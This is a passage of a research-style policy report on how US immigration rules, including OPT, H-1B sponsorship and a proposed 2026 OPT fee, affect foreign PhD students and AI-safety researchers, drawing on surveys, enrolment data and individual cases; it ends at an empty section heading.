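Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS AI conferences, the share of sampled authors at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The share of authors of Chinese origin rose from 29% to nearly half, and more of them were choosing to stay in China.

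According to the news site Hvylya, a more recent count by *The Economist* found that the share of conference authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees who had remained in China rose from a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025. The share who returned to China after graduate study abroad more than doubled. The 2025 authors include many younger people, so the count is consistent with the finding that 87 of the 100 stayed, but it suggests that the younger group may be more willing to go home. The count doesn't measure how many people left American universities, because "abroad" also includes other countries.

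Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved the year before last and 11 moved last year. More AI researchers were still entering the country than leaving it, according to Fortune (2026).

An 80% drop in one year is hard to reconcile with the 18% fall in new international students in autumn 2025. The two figures count different people, and part of the 80% drop may also be due to recent moves by researchers that have not yet shown up in the data.

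### Why foreign PhDs rarely join start-ups

Foreign PhDs who stay in the US to work in industry are less likely than Americans to join start-ups. Roach and Skrentny (2019), in *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups*, followed 2,324 PhDs from graduate school into their first jobs. Among those who went into industrial research and development, 15.8% of the Americans joined a start-up, compared with 6.8% of the foreign PhDs.

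The survey began in 2010 and covered students at 39 leading research universities. The researchers asked students about their career preferences before they had jobs, so the students couldn't adjust their answers to fit the jobs they ended up with. The researchers later resurveyed the same people and filled gaps from LinkedIn and university websites. The students graduated between 2010 and 2016, according to Physics World's *Visa policies may restrict access to talent for US tech start-ups*.

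TechNewsLit (2019) reports the application and offer rates:

| | US PhDs | Foreign PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to a start-up | 47% | 41% |
| Received an offer, among those who applied | 62% | 58% |
| Took a first job at a start-up | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that about 29% of the Americans and 24% of the foreigners had an offer from a start-up. Of those with an offer, about 54% of the Americans worked at a start-up, compared with only 29% of the foreigners. If foreigners had accepted offers as often as Americans, about 13% would have joined start-ups, closing two-thirds of the gap with Americans. The paper estimates that foreigners with an offer were 56% less likely to work at a start-up than Americans with one. This difference is a little larger than the raw percentages imply, presumably because the estimate adjusts for other differences between the groups.

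As students, the foreigners surveyed were more interested in start-ups than the Americans, more tolerant of risk and less concerned about high pay, according to *Visa Concerns Deter Foreign-Born PhDs from Working in Startups* (Lefkowitz, 2019). These findings are evidence against the alternative explanation that foreigners prefer large, safe companies.

The evidence fits visas better as an explanation, since established companies are more able to sponsor them. Foreign PhDs who started at an established company and later got a green card were more likely to move to a start-up than to another established company. Foreign PhDs who already had permanent residence when they graduated applied to start-ups about as often as Americans did, according to The PIE News' *US H1-B policies put startups at a disadvantage, study finds* (2019).

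Roach and Skrentny found that differences in sponsorship only partly explain the gap, and they acknowledged that they could not directly link visa policy to hiring. People with green cards also tend to have more savings and experience, which could make a start-up more attractive. The gap was much smaller in physics, where 15.2% of Americans and 10.9% of foreigners joined start-ups.

### Does the same apply to safety non-profits?

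The start-up result should apply best to small for-profit safety companies, which compete with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the same foreign PhDs and have to use the H-1B lottery. Their disadvantage has probably grown since the study. When the earliest graduates in the sample were looking for work, the H-1B cap could take months to fill, so there was no lottery. Now there is one, and it favours high salaries. Sponsoring an H-1B cost $5,000 to $10,000 according to the study, and DHS's proposed fee would raise that more than tenfold.

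The study did not cover non-profits, and cap-exempt ones avoid both the lottery and the proposed fee. In contrast to the start-up pattern, a foreign PhD who mainly wants to stay in the US might therefore be safer accepting an offer from a cap-exempt non-profit such as FAR.AI than from a large company.

Roach and Skrentny suggest that, apart from the lottery, foreign PhDs may also worry that a start-up will fail and leave them without a visa. A non-profit that depends on one or two grants carries a similar risk. Small employers may also avoid sponsorship because it takes time and legal work, even when they are exempt from the cap.

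No study seems to have compared how often foreign and American researchers accept offers from safety non-profits. The start-up study doesn't show that these non-profits lose foreign candidates at the same rate as start-ups, but for now it is a reason for a small non-profit to tell applicants early whether it can sponsor them, and on what basis.

### People who graduated in 2025

The physics figures are the first to show where foreign PhDs went after the 2025 changes. Every winter, the American Institute of Physics asks new physics PhDs where they live, and it contacts the advisers of those who don't reply. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that about 29% of non-citizens who graduated in the 2024–25 academic year were living abroad at the time of the survey, up from 16% a year earlier. This was the largest one-year rise in about 30 years of data.

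The survey didn't ask people why they left. Mulvey writes that visa policy and changes to science funding "certainly" influenced the increase, but the data don't show how much each contributed. The share leaving also rose among American citizens, who don't need a visa, from 5% to 9% and then to almost 12% over two years. In the second year, it rose by about 13 percentage points among non-citizens and three among citizens. Visa policy could explain the ten-point difference, but funding cuts may also affect foreigners more, for example because they can't wait as long for a new post.

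A single year's figure may also be an outlier. Dan Gross, a co-author of the dissertation study, said in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) that the share leaving had been nearly as high at other times in the past 30 years. He thought it would take another year or two of data to be sure.

Physics matters to AI safety because some of its researchers trained as physicists, including several of Anthropic's early staff. But new physics PhDs often rely on grant-funded postdocs, while about 65% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019. Cuts to research grants should therefore push fewer AI graduates abroad, and the jump in physics is probably larger than any in AI. There is a similar shift in biomedicine, though only in what young researchers say they plan to do: the share likely to stay in the US fell by 21 percentage points in six months, according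 to Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*

It is too early to tell how many of the 2025 graduates will stay long term, because OPT delays the hardest step, getting an H-1B. Nearly all foreign PhDs in American industry start on OPT, and most then move to an H-1B, according to a 2021 brief by Roach and Skrentny for the Scholars Strategy Network. A computer scientist who graduated in May 2025 can work until about mid-2028 without an H-1B. A survey in 2026 would count that person as having stayed, even if they later lose every H-1B lottery and have to leave.

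The publication method will take even longer because it needs five years of data after each person graduates. For that reason, Shvadron and colleagues stopped at people who graduated in 2019. They could not calculate the same five-year rate for 2025 graduates until 2030, or a 15-year rate until 2040. Repeating Sheehan and Zhuang's check on a new group of conference authors would be faster, because it only requires finding out where each person works now. To be useful for immigration policy, the check would also have to record who was on a student visa at the start.

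## Surveys and reports of students choosing other countries

International applications to PhD programmes at leading American universities fell 21% for autumn 2026, but it is much less clear how many of the missing applicants went to another country. Very few AI safety researchers are on record as leaving or avoiding the United States because of its immigration rules.

News reports often run together five kinds of evidence:

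| Evidence | What the student has done | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Told someone that visa rules concern them | They apply anyway |
| Intention | Said they plan to go elsewhere, or would consider it | They change their mind or don't get in |
| Application | Applied to universities, often in several countries | They get no offer, or several |
| Accepted offer | Agreed to take a place | They can't get a visa |
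| Actual move | Started studying or working in another country | They come back later |

Many surveys also question universities about their students, so the answers are secondhand. If 75% of universities report that students are worried about deportation, far fewer than 75% of students may be worried, because a university can answer yes after hearing from a handful of them.

### AI researchers before 2025

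In two surveys from 2019, many AI researchers in the US already considered the country's visa system a serious problem, but those who had left cited family or work more often than visas.

Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, surveyed people who had recently earned AI doctorates at 20 leading American universities. Working for Georgetown's CSET, they emailed 2,325 people, and 254 of them (11%) completed the survey. Of these, 43 worked outside the US and explained in their own words why they had left:

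| Reason for leaving | Share of the 43 |
|---|---|
| Family, including a partner's career | 50% |
| Research opportunities abroad | 35% |
| Immigration, such as an expiring visa or limits on a spouse | 23% |
| Limited or unappealing opportunities in the US | 15% |

People could give more than one reason. When given a list of reasons instead, 33% rated the immigration system "extremely" relevant to their decision, and 59% rated it at least somewhat relevant.

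The 23% who raised immigration unprompted were ten people. Even if the 43 were a random sample of everyone who left, the true share could be from about 13% to 38%. The 43 also seem to include about ten American citizens. If all ten people who cited immigration were foreigners, they made up about 30% of the foreigners among the 43.

Family and immigration reasons can also overlap. Among non-citizens in the US who had serious trouble with the immigration system, 44% said it involved a visa for a spouse or relative. Someone who left because their partner could not work in California might have given either reason.

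The survey also shows that people who worry about immigration may not leave. Of the non-citizens working in the US, 60% reported significant immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those working as foreigners in other countries. More than three-quarters of the people with difficulties in the US said this made them more likely to leave, but all of them were still there. Of those on temporary visas, 74% planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship, and 84% had used OPT at some point.

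The sample overrepresented academics, who made up 54% of it, whereas an earlier CSET study of careers found only 34% of such graduates in academia. It also included too few people born in China. They made up 8% of the sample, half their share of American STEM doctorates, partly because the researchers had trouble finding email addresses for graduates now working in China. The survey therefore probably missed some of the people who had gone home.

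*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers around the world. The team, which included staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey in September and October 2019. Of the 209 who lived in the US, 69% said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to high-quality AI research there. The share was 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada and at most 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France, though only about 20 to 55 people answered in each of these countries.

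The 69% figure measures respondents' concern about American research, not their own plans. A US citizen could agree with the statement after failing to hire a foreign student. When respondents were asked about moving, the US was the most popular destination. Of those living outside the US, 58% saw a greater than 25% chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35% for Britain.

Respondents most often chose professional opportunities as a factor that would matter in a move (91%), followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and personal relationships (60%). Only 24% chose immigration difficulties in the country where they lived, but 40% of those in the US with an undergraduate degree from abroad did. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics and tended to have less-cited work, so the survey may underrepresent company researchers and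 highly cited researchers.

Interest in a long American career was also falling before 2025. FWD.us' *Advanced International STEM Students Increasingly Anticipate Shorter-Term Work Stays After Graduation* compares surveys from 2021 and 2024 of foreigners considering an advanced STEM degree in the US. The share who wanted to work there afterwards fell only from 75% to 70%, but the share who wanted to stay for at least four years fell from 42% to 29%. FWD.us, which campaigns for more immigration, suggests the shortage of green cards was probably one cause. But respondents described what they would want if a visa were easy to get, and interest in long stays also declined among students considering Australia and Britain.

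### What students have said since 2025

In a 2026 survey of graduate schools, 74% reported that newly admitted foreign students had expressed concern about their visa status or deportation, and 60% reported that current students were concerned about losing OPT (Council of Graduate Schools, *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States*, 2026). Students in Los Angeles raised similar concerns when DHS issued its fixed-admission rule (Farzan, *International students say new visa limits are adding to uncertainty they experience*, 2026).

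Briefly's *International student demand remains high for now*, which summarizes an Inside Higher Ed article from mid-2025, cites a survey in which 55% of foreign students were concerned about pursuing their degree in the US but 91% still planned to continue.

The recruitment company IDP surveyed more than 5,800 prospective and current students from 118 countries and regions. According to The PIE News' *Emerging Futures 9*, 78% were comparing several destinations, up from 66% in October 2024. Among those who had given up on studying abroad, 26% cited difficulty getting a visa, up from 20% in the previous survey. The survey covered students interested in any country, so these figures also reflect stricter rules in places such as Canada and Australia.

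Answers about what someone would do under different rules are weaker evidence. In another survey, 70% of prospective students said they would consider changing destination for better visa conditions (Times Higher Education's *Non-Anglo countries ‘increasingly favoured’ for study abroad*), but they did not have to commit to a change or name a university that would admit them. The Institute for Progress survey on OPT fees has the same limitation.

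Universities' predictions are even less direct evidence of what students will do. In Open Doors' *Fall Snapshot Key Findings 2025* (2025), 92% of institutions said that foreign students would probably choose other countries if OPT did not exist. The institutions may well be right, but they have an interest in keeping OPT. In 2026, 78% of graduate schools told the Council of Graduate Schools that they expected fewer applications because of the fixed-admission rule, which Judge Saylor has since struck down.

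The US remains the destination prospective students search for most on Keystone's course-listing sites, with 18% of searches in 2026. Britain is second with 10%.

### Applications for autumn 2026

International PhD applications fell 21% at 55 members of the Association of American Universities, a group of large research universities. Applications from Americans rose 3%, according to Miller and Smith in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. Both work for the association, which lobbies for federal research money, but the figures are counts from the universities' own records.

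Most PhD applicants for autumn 2026 would have applied around the end of 2025, when they already knew about the interview pause, the revocations and the social-media checks. DHS issued its final fixed-admission rule in July 2026 and proposed the $70,000 OPT fee in October, so neither can explain the drop, though both could affect applications for 2027.

The Council of Graduate Schools also found that international applications fell for doctorates and, more sharply, for master's degrees. In physics, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received over 17% fewer international PhD applications, with 26% fewer from China and 27% fewer from India, while American applications rose by nearly 10%, according to Physics Today's *The US is losing appeal for international students* (2026). More than 60% of the 81 physics and astronomy departments in an AIP survey also reported a fall.

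Nobody seems to have published a figure for computing in 2026. The latest data, from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, show that international PhD applications to 63 computing departments and schools rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025. But the 2025 applicants were seeking places for 2025–26, according to the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, so most of them probably applied before President Trump took office in January 2025. The association's next survey should be the first to show whether computing followed physics.

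If international applications in computing also fell by a fifth, departments would still have many more applicants than places. In 2025 they reported 36,450 international applications and 4,245 offers, or roughly nine applications per offer, though slightly different groups of departments reported the two figures. A smaller pool would therefore matter most if the strongest applicants dropped out first, which they might do because they can get good offers elsewhere. Application totals do not show whether this happened.

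The number of people starting computer science PhDs at the 63 departments fell 15% in 2025, even though applications were the highest in the series, so a shortage of applicants cannot explain this drop either. Universities may have had less money for new students, or admitted students may have been unable to get visas.

### Who turned down an offer

The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* reports that in summer 2025, foreign students were accepting PhD offers at least as often as before, but master's offers less often. This matches the enrolment figures for that autumn, when only the number of master's students fell.

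The schools also reported why students had declined. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Graduate Student Admissions* (2025), 48% of schools that responded mentioned the visa process, 36% the cost of the degree, 25% political unrest and 19% personal safety. These figures don't show how many students declined for each reason. Only 72 of the 433 schools contacted responded, and those with the worst problems may have been more likely to take part. The schools answered in June and July, when many students who had accepted a place were still waiting for a visa.

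In 2026 the Council of Graduate Schools found that students were again declining offers because of visas and cost, and 43% of schools reported funding as a reason. A school counsellor writing in Times Higher Education's *Why students are avoiding the US* knew of students who had turned down even full scholarships at American universities, citing safety, visas and politics.

### Did other countries gain the students?

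Studyportals' *International students turn away from the US and Canada* reports a survey of 461 universities in 63 countries. It found that international enrolment rose at universities in Asia, Europe and Britain in the August–October 2025 intake, as we would expect if students were switching countries. Among the American universities, 85% called visa policy a major barrier to enrolment, up from 58% in 2024.

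GMAC's *The Great Re-Routing of Global Business Talent* (2026) reports that international applications to business schools for 2025–26 classes rose in Asia and in Europe outside Britain, but fell in Britain, Canada and the US. Many of these applicants would have applied before the American changes, and MBA applicants may have different priorities from people who want to study machine learning. Still, the fall in Canada is a reason to doubt that students who avoid the US simply go to the nearest English-speaking country.

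These results are consistent with some switching, but they do not prove it. Enrolment in Germany can grow because more Indians want to study there, even if none of them would otherwise have gone to the US. Someone who avoids the US may also stay at home or take a job. Measuring switching would require following the same applicants across several countries, which none of these surveys did. Still, in a spring 2026 survey of American colleges, 77% of those explaining the fall in applications believed that students might be choosing universities abroad, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *What's behind the dropoff in international applications in the U.S.*

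### People who left or could not get in

Zifan Wang is the clearest case of a safety researcher who could not return to the US. He has a PhD from Carnegie Mellon, worked at the Center for AI Safety and then led a group at Scale AI, where he studied the safety of AI agents and the robustness of models' guardrails, according to The Org's *Zifan Wang*. He was a research scientist at Meta when he visited his family in China and could not get the O-1 visa stamp he needed to re-enter the US. After about seven years in the US, he moved from San Francisco to London and said he looked forward to talking to people there "working on AI and AI safety", NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy* reported.

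*What is ‘genius visa’, held by Meta scientist denied US re-entry* (Gupta, 2026) covered the case in January 2026. Wang said the problem was his visa, although some headlines suggested that border officers had turned him away. According to Particle's *Meta AI Researcher Denied U.S. Reentry on O‑1 Visa, Relocates to London*, he gave no official reason for the refusal, so it is impossible to tell whether any policies introduced since 2025 played a part. His case shows that even an O-1 does not guarantee that researchers who travel abroad can return.

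There are probably other cases. Many of the students who spoke to Physics Today asked for anonymity because they feared for their future visa applications, and someone who never comes to the US has no job there to quit, so there is no departure for a reporter to notice. AI safety is also so small a field that surveys of students or AI researchers would not show a serious loss. If immigration problems drove out 2% of the roughly 1,100 people in the field, 22 people would leave.

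Outside AI safety, Physics Today describes a German student who wanted to study AI with a particular mentor in the US. The US government refused the visa, and the student is now doing a PhD in Britain. An Iranian physicist had a PhD place at an American university, which deferred it in both 2024 and 2025 because the visa had not arrived. The physicist eventually went to Canada. These visa problems began before Trump returned to office, so the new travel ban did not originally cause them.

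Patrick Thaw, a University of Michigan undergraduate, had spent two years in the US before leaving for an internship in Singapore. He was trying to renew his student visa in June 2025 when the travel ban kept him from returning, according to Michigan Public's *University of Michigan student left the US for an internship* (2026). When his friends began a new semester, he joined them by video call.

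Other people chose to leave. Miki Habryn gave up a job at OpenAI in summer 2025 and moved to Stockholm with her wife and six-year-old daughter. She wanted more stability for her daughter than she expected under Trump (Pringle, 2025, *This OpenAI engineer left her dream job and San Francisco home*). A Chinese student named Li left New York after three years for graduate school and work in Hong Kong because she did not want to go through the green-card process (BusinessWorld, *Trump visa cuts and tariff hikes turn more Chinese students away*). Only Li's departure should be counted as a visa loss, since Habryn left for political and family reasons.

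Some people interested in AI safety have never tried to move. *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* (lamparita, 2026), a forum post from January, asked whether a Latin American would have to migrate to the US to make a big contribution. The writer's main concern was that many policy jobs require US citizenship, a barrier that existed long before 2025.

### People who came or stayed

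At least 1,798 foreigners started computer science PhDs in 2025 at the departments that reported to the Computing Research Association, making up about two-thirds of all new students. News stories concentrate on people who couldn't come, so individual cases will exaggerate how common that is.

Some of the people who came had to try repeatedly. Physics Today reports that a Nigerian student who had held a PhD place since 2024 didn't get a visa until late 2025. The US then extended its travel ban to Nigeria, and the student is afraid to visit a spouse and child in Britain but plans to finish the degree. A physics student with Russian and European citizenship was stuck in Europe for more than a year, then sued the US government for a decision and got a visa within two weeks. That student returned in late 2025 but is now less inclined to pursue a career in the US.

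Students who stay are also preparing to leave at short notice. At Illinois, foreign PhD students are applying for master's degrees so they will have a qualification if they cannot finish their doctorates. Abdullah Alhag, a Libyan at Ohio State University, plans to complete his experiments there and write his thesis abroad. He will still count as a success in the university's enrolment and graduation records, though he has already decided to look for work elsewhere.

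At least one safety researcher has taken a step towards staying permanently. In November 2025 USCIS approved a national interest waiver for a Chinese researcher in Washington state who works on language model safety, according to WeGreened's *Success Story*. WeGreened is a law firm advertising its services, so it has no reason to publicise refusals. The researcher would still face the long green-card queue for people born in China.

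### Other reasons to go elsewhere

Problems with research funding are the strongest alternative explanation for the decline in PhD students. The universities in the association's survey admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026, including fewer Americans, even though more Americans had applied. Miller and Smith attribute this to cancelled grants and uncertain federal budgets. So some foreign students who would have come in 2026 applied but weren't admitted because there were fewer places.

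Funding cuts explain the drop in foreign applications less well than visas, the prospects for working afterwards and the cost of the degree. American applications to the same programmes rose while foreign ones fell by a fifth. Foreign students do have more reason to worry about cuts, because they are ineligible for fellowships reserved for citizens. But their applications fell even more for master's degrees, where most students pay their own way and research grants matter little.

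Many students have several reasons for choosing another country. Jess Concepcion, a microbiology student from the Philippines, gave up his plan for an American doctorate in 2025 and turned to programmes in Switzerland and Singapore. DePillis and Young, in *Asia taking in foreign students purged by US*, attribute his decision to the pause in visa interviews, the threats to deport students for political speech and the cuts to research. A survey that let him choose only one reason would leave out the others.

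US politics, rather than visa difficulties, put others off. Alexandra Trettin, a German physicist working in Britain, had an offer in Texas but told AIP's magazine that the political situation, especially attacks on LGBT rights, made the US "completely unattractive".

Pay is probably a reason for researchers to stay in the US. The largest AI companies and some non-profits in California offer safety researchers salaries that few employers abroad can match, so those who leave for immigration reasons may give up a lot of money. PhD students have less income to lose, and the cost of living in the US can be a reason for them to choose a funded place in Europe.

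AI safety jobs abroad are also getting better, which gives students in the field another reason to choose other countries. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes Britain's growing influence in the field. London has the government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. Anthropic has taken London offices with room for 800 staff, up from 200 (TechRound's *Is London becoming the world's next AI capital?*), though not all of those jobs will be in safety. More than 200 people attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) in March.

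A researcher who takes a job in London in 2026 may therefore simply prefer it to one in Berkeley. London's growth also makes US employers more likely to lose researchers to visa problems, because a researcher stuck abroad can now find good safety work without returning.

Britain has visa limits too. Some years ago Dragon God, a master's student in computer science, wrote in *Dragon God's Shortform* that their plans for a career in AI safety depended first on "what allows me to remain in the UK". They wanted to spend a year or two on independent research, but their visa made that impractical.

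## The dispute over OPT and the 2026 fee proposal

In October 2026 DHS proposed to charge universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a foreign student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. A university would pay $100,000 for a machine-learning PhD who used all three years of OPT. The rule is not final, and courts may strike it down if DHS adopts it. *Trump Admin. Expects Institutions to Pay $70K OPT Fee* (Alonso, 2026) reports that conservatives had complained about OPT for years before the proposal and that several Republican members of Congress want to end the programme.

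### What critics object to

The critics' best point may be about pay. An H-1B employer must commit to a minimum wage, but initial OPT has no wage floor, and graduates can work unpaid. STEM OPT does require pay comparable to that of similar American workers, but *ICE's Controversial Foreign Student Employment Programs Not Protecting U.S. Workers*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, says SEVP has never done the wage analysis that the regulation requires. If that is right, the government doesn't know how many employers comply. Salaried safety research usually pays far more than any likely minimum, so a wage floor would mainly affect volunteers and fellows on small stipends.

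Critics also object that foreign students who count as non-residents for tax purposes are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes, as are their employers. Together, the employee and employer shares would come to 15.3% of salary, or $7,650 on $50,000. NumbersUSA (2024), which campaigns for lower immigration, cites an estimate that the exemption costs over $4.1 billion a year. That figure is $7,650 multiplied by 539,382 students, but according to the Congressional Research Service, only 344,686 people had OPT permission in 2023, which would put the cost at about $2.6 billion. Not all of them worked a full year, which would lower the cost, but many earned more than $50,000, which would raise it.

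The exemption makes a foreign master's graduate 7.65% cheaper to employ than an American on the same salary. It generally ends after five calendar years as a student in the US, so it rarely applies to someone who has just finished a six-year PhD there.

DHS's main complaint is fraud. Alonso reports that DHS cites an NBC investigation, which found that over 4,000 students had used shell companies to fake employment, and its own, which found 10,000 people on OPT working for "highly suspect employers". Some of these employers were newly formed, and some listed home addresses as the workplace of hundreds of students. The 10,000 are about 3% of people on OPT, according to the Institute for Progress, and DHS has not established that all of them committed fraud. The true number of fraud cases could also be higher, since DHS can only count those it has noticed. Initial OPT is easy to abuse because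 the employer doesn't have to sign anything or enrol in E-Verify.

The last complaint is that OPT lets companies avoid the limits on H-1B visas. The Center for Immigration Studies' *DHS’s Crackdown on OPT Fraud Will Not Fix the Program’s Biggest Problems* calls OPT a "work-around" because Congress caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year but has not capped OPT. The history of the STEM extension supports this. In March 2008 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, recommended to Congress that the government extend OPT from 12 to 29 months to relieve the shortage of H-1B visas. The Bush administration did so the next month, according to the economist Clemens in *Taxes on High-Skill Immigration* (2026).

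Defenders mostly argue that OPT attracts talented people who would otherwise study elsewhere. NAFSA's *The Benefits of F-1 Optional Practical Training* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 6,000 international students, most of whom said the chance to work after graduation strongly influenced them.

### Whether OPT is legal without an act of Congress

Immigration officials built OPT through regulations over several decades, and Congress has never passed a law creating it. In 2015, a federal judge struck down the 2008 STEM extension because the government had issued it without first inviting public comments. That October, DHS proposed the replacement that became the current 24-month extension.

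The Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, a group representing American tech workers, then challenged the replacement and OPT itself. It argued that the law defines an F-1 student as someone who comes to the US solely to study, so anyone who has finished their course no longer qualifies. In October 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It held that the definition decides who may enter as a student, but that a separate section lets DHS set the "time" and "conditions" of the stay, and that DHS can use that power to allow training related to the degree. Congress had also amended the student-visa law many times without ending practical training. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

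The 2022 ruling upheld OPT as lawful, but it does not resolve the complaint that a programme this large should have Congress's approval. The ruling also gives students less security than a statute would, because it allows DHS to offer OPT but does not require it to. The department could therefore shorten or abolish the programme through a new regulation.

### How the STEM extensions affected foreign students

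The number of foreign STEM graduates on OPT grew by 400% after the first extension in 2008, according to the Pew Research Center. The extension didn't cause all of that growth. Foreign enrolment was rising anyway, and a graduate with a longer permit is counted in more years of data.

Economists estimate the extension's effect by comparing foreign students who could benefit from it with similar people who could not, before and after the change. If enrolment in computer science rises by 30% while enrolment in ineligible subjects rises by 10%, they attribute the difference to the extension. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the extension. A boom in technology jobs that attracted foreign students to computer science at the same time would make the extension look more effective than it was.

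The 2008 change lengthened the maximum period of OPT for STEM graduates by 142%. According to Clemens, Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues found that this raised foreign enrolment by about 18% for bachelor's degrees and 30% for master's degrees. The increase at doctoral level was smaller and could have been due to chance. That makes sense, because a student choosing a funded PhD has less tuition to earn back.

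There is less evidence on whether the extensions made graduates stay permanently. Clemens cites a 2019 study by Demirci which found that the extensions lengthened graduates' stays, as one would expect from a longer permit. About half of those on STEM OPT go on to an H-1B, and the longer permit probably helps because it allows more attempts at the lottery.

One early study used a national survey of graduates living in the US. A rise in STEM degrees in that sample could mean that more foreign students chose STEM subjects or that more foreign STEM graduates stayed in the US, and the data can't fully separate the two.

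The effect of the 2016 extension is harder to isolate. It added only seven months to the previous maximum, and Trump's first election win, six months after it took effect, may have deterred some students.

### How foreign graduates affect American workers

Research is mixed on whether OPT helps or harms American workers. Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a 2026 study that found the STEM extension increased the number of Americans earning STEM degrees, and another study that linked the extension to more new businesses and more demand for skilled American workers. The Chamber represents employers who hire people on OPT, and Shen does not discuss research that found harm.

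Neufeld (2019), in *Optional Practical Training (OPT) and International Students After Graduation*, linked higher OPT numbers in a region to more patents and higher average earnings. But graduates move to where jobs are plentiful and well paid, so high wages may attract people on OPT rather than result from their work.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns people with doctorates. In 2006 the Harvard economist George Borjas compared people who earned PhDs at about the same time in fields that had received many foreign students and fields that had received few. He found that when foreign students increased the supply of doctorates in a field by 10%, the earnings of competing graduates fell by 3% to 4%. About half of the fall came from more people taking low-paid postdoctoral posts. His method assumes that foreign students did not choose fields because of changes in pay. If Americans were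 already leaving a field because its pay was falling, and universities replaced them with foreigners, he would have overstated the harm.

Bound, Khanna and Morales modelled the American computer industry from 1994 to 2001. In their model, computer scientists' wages would have been 2.6% to 5.1% higher in 2001 without the immigration of the 1990s, and more Americans would have worked in the field. But Americans as a whole gained from cheaper products and more innovation.

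Neither of these studies measured OPT, and the period they cover ended long before either extension. But they show that foreign graduates can lower the pay of Americans with the same skills even when the country benefits overall. In AI safety, the competition is probably strongest at junior level, where fellowship programmes train more people each year than the field has had jobs for. An experienced foreign researcher who can supervise others may instead create openings for Americans.

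### The bill for one PhD

A university would have to pay the fee before a DSO could enter the OPT recommendation in SEVIS. DHS hopes that universities will then recommend "only high achieving" students whose work relates directly to their degree. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OPT was "never meant to be a back door into the American workforce".

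| What a PhD student uses | Calculation | Total fee |
|---|---|---|
| OPT after graduation only | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| OPT and STEM OPT | $70,000 + $30,000 | $100,000 |
| A summer internship on OPT before graduation, then OPT and STEM OPT | $70,000 + $30,000 + $30,000 | $130,000 |
| A summer internship on CPT, then OPT and STEM OPT | $70,000 + $30,000 | $100,000 |

In the third case, the internship is the student's first OPT, so the university would owe the $70,000 payment perhaps years before graduation. It would owe this even if the student later dropped out or left the country. A second summer on OPT would bring the total to $160,000. Shen warns that a student could incur "the same fee multiple times", but DHS's summary sets $30,000 for "any subsequent OPT", which supports the lower totals used here.

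The fee doesn't apply to CPT, so universities would have a strong reason to authorise internships that way. In August, SEVP tried to restrict CPT, which would have closed this option for many doctoral students. They still have it only because of Judge Kobick's injunction.

### Who would pay when the employer is a small non-profit

DHS suggests that universities could pass the cost on to students or employers, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Certified Schools’ First OPT Recommendations* (2026). Some universities already charge for OPT paperwork. Brown University announced a new charge for OPT after graduation in *ISSS Administrative and Maintenance Fees Update* (2026). The University of Minnesota charges $400 for a STEM OPT request, according to its *New Fee for STEM OPT Extension and Academic Training Update Applications*. The proposed $30,000 fee for a STEM extension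 is 75 times that amount.

Suppose a ten-person safety non-profit wants to hire a new PhD at $120,000 a year, FAR.AI's lowest salary for a research scientist.

The university has little reason to pay. PhD students generally pay no tuition themselves, so the university has no surplus from their fees to spend, and they are about to leave. A rich university might pay for a few outstanding people, but a department with 30 foreign graduates a year would owe $2.1 million before any of them applied for STEM OPT.

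The graduate would also struggle to pay. The first $70,000 is due before they start work, and is more than a year and a half of a $45,000 annual stipend. A bank might lend the money to someone with an offer from Anthropic, but a one-year contract at a grant-funded non-profit would be poor security for the loan.

The employer would therefore have to pay the fee. Spread over three years, $100,000 adds $33,333 a year to the cost of the hire, which is 28% of a $120,000 salary or 12% of $280,000, Anthropic's median salary for sponsored jobs. The non-profit couldn't easily recover the money by cutting the researcher's salary, because STEM OPT requires pay in line with that of similar American staff.

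A non-profit that is exempt from the H-1B cap could spend much less by filing an H-1B petition before the student graduates and skipping OPT. It would avoid the OPT fee, the lottery and the proposed $103,265 H-1B fee, and would probably pay less than $10,000 in legal and government costs. One drawback is that the researcher's six years on an H-1B would start immediately.

A for-profit safety start-up can't do this. If DHS finalises both fees, hiring a new PhD on OPT and later moving them to an H-1B would cost $203,265 in fees alone.

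The proposed fee would probably hurt fellowships most. A four-month Anthropic fellowship pays about $67,000, less than the fee for the OPT recommendation, and Anthropic does not sponsor fellows for an H-1B. Programmes that support J-1 visas, such as Astra and MATS, could still take people on those visas, because the proposal covers only F-1 students.

### DHS's assumption about enrolment

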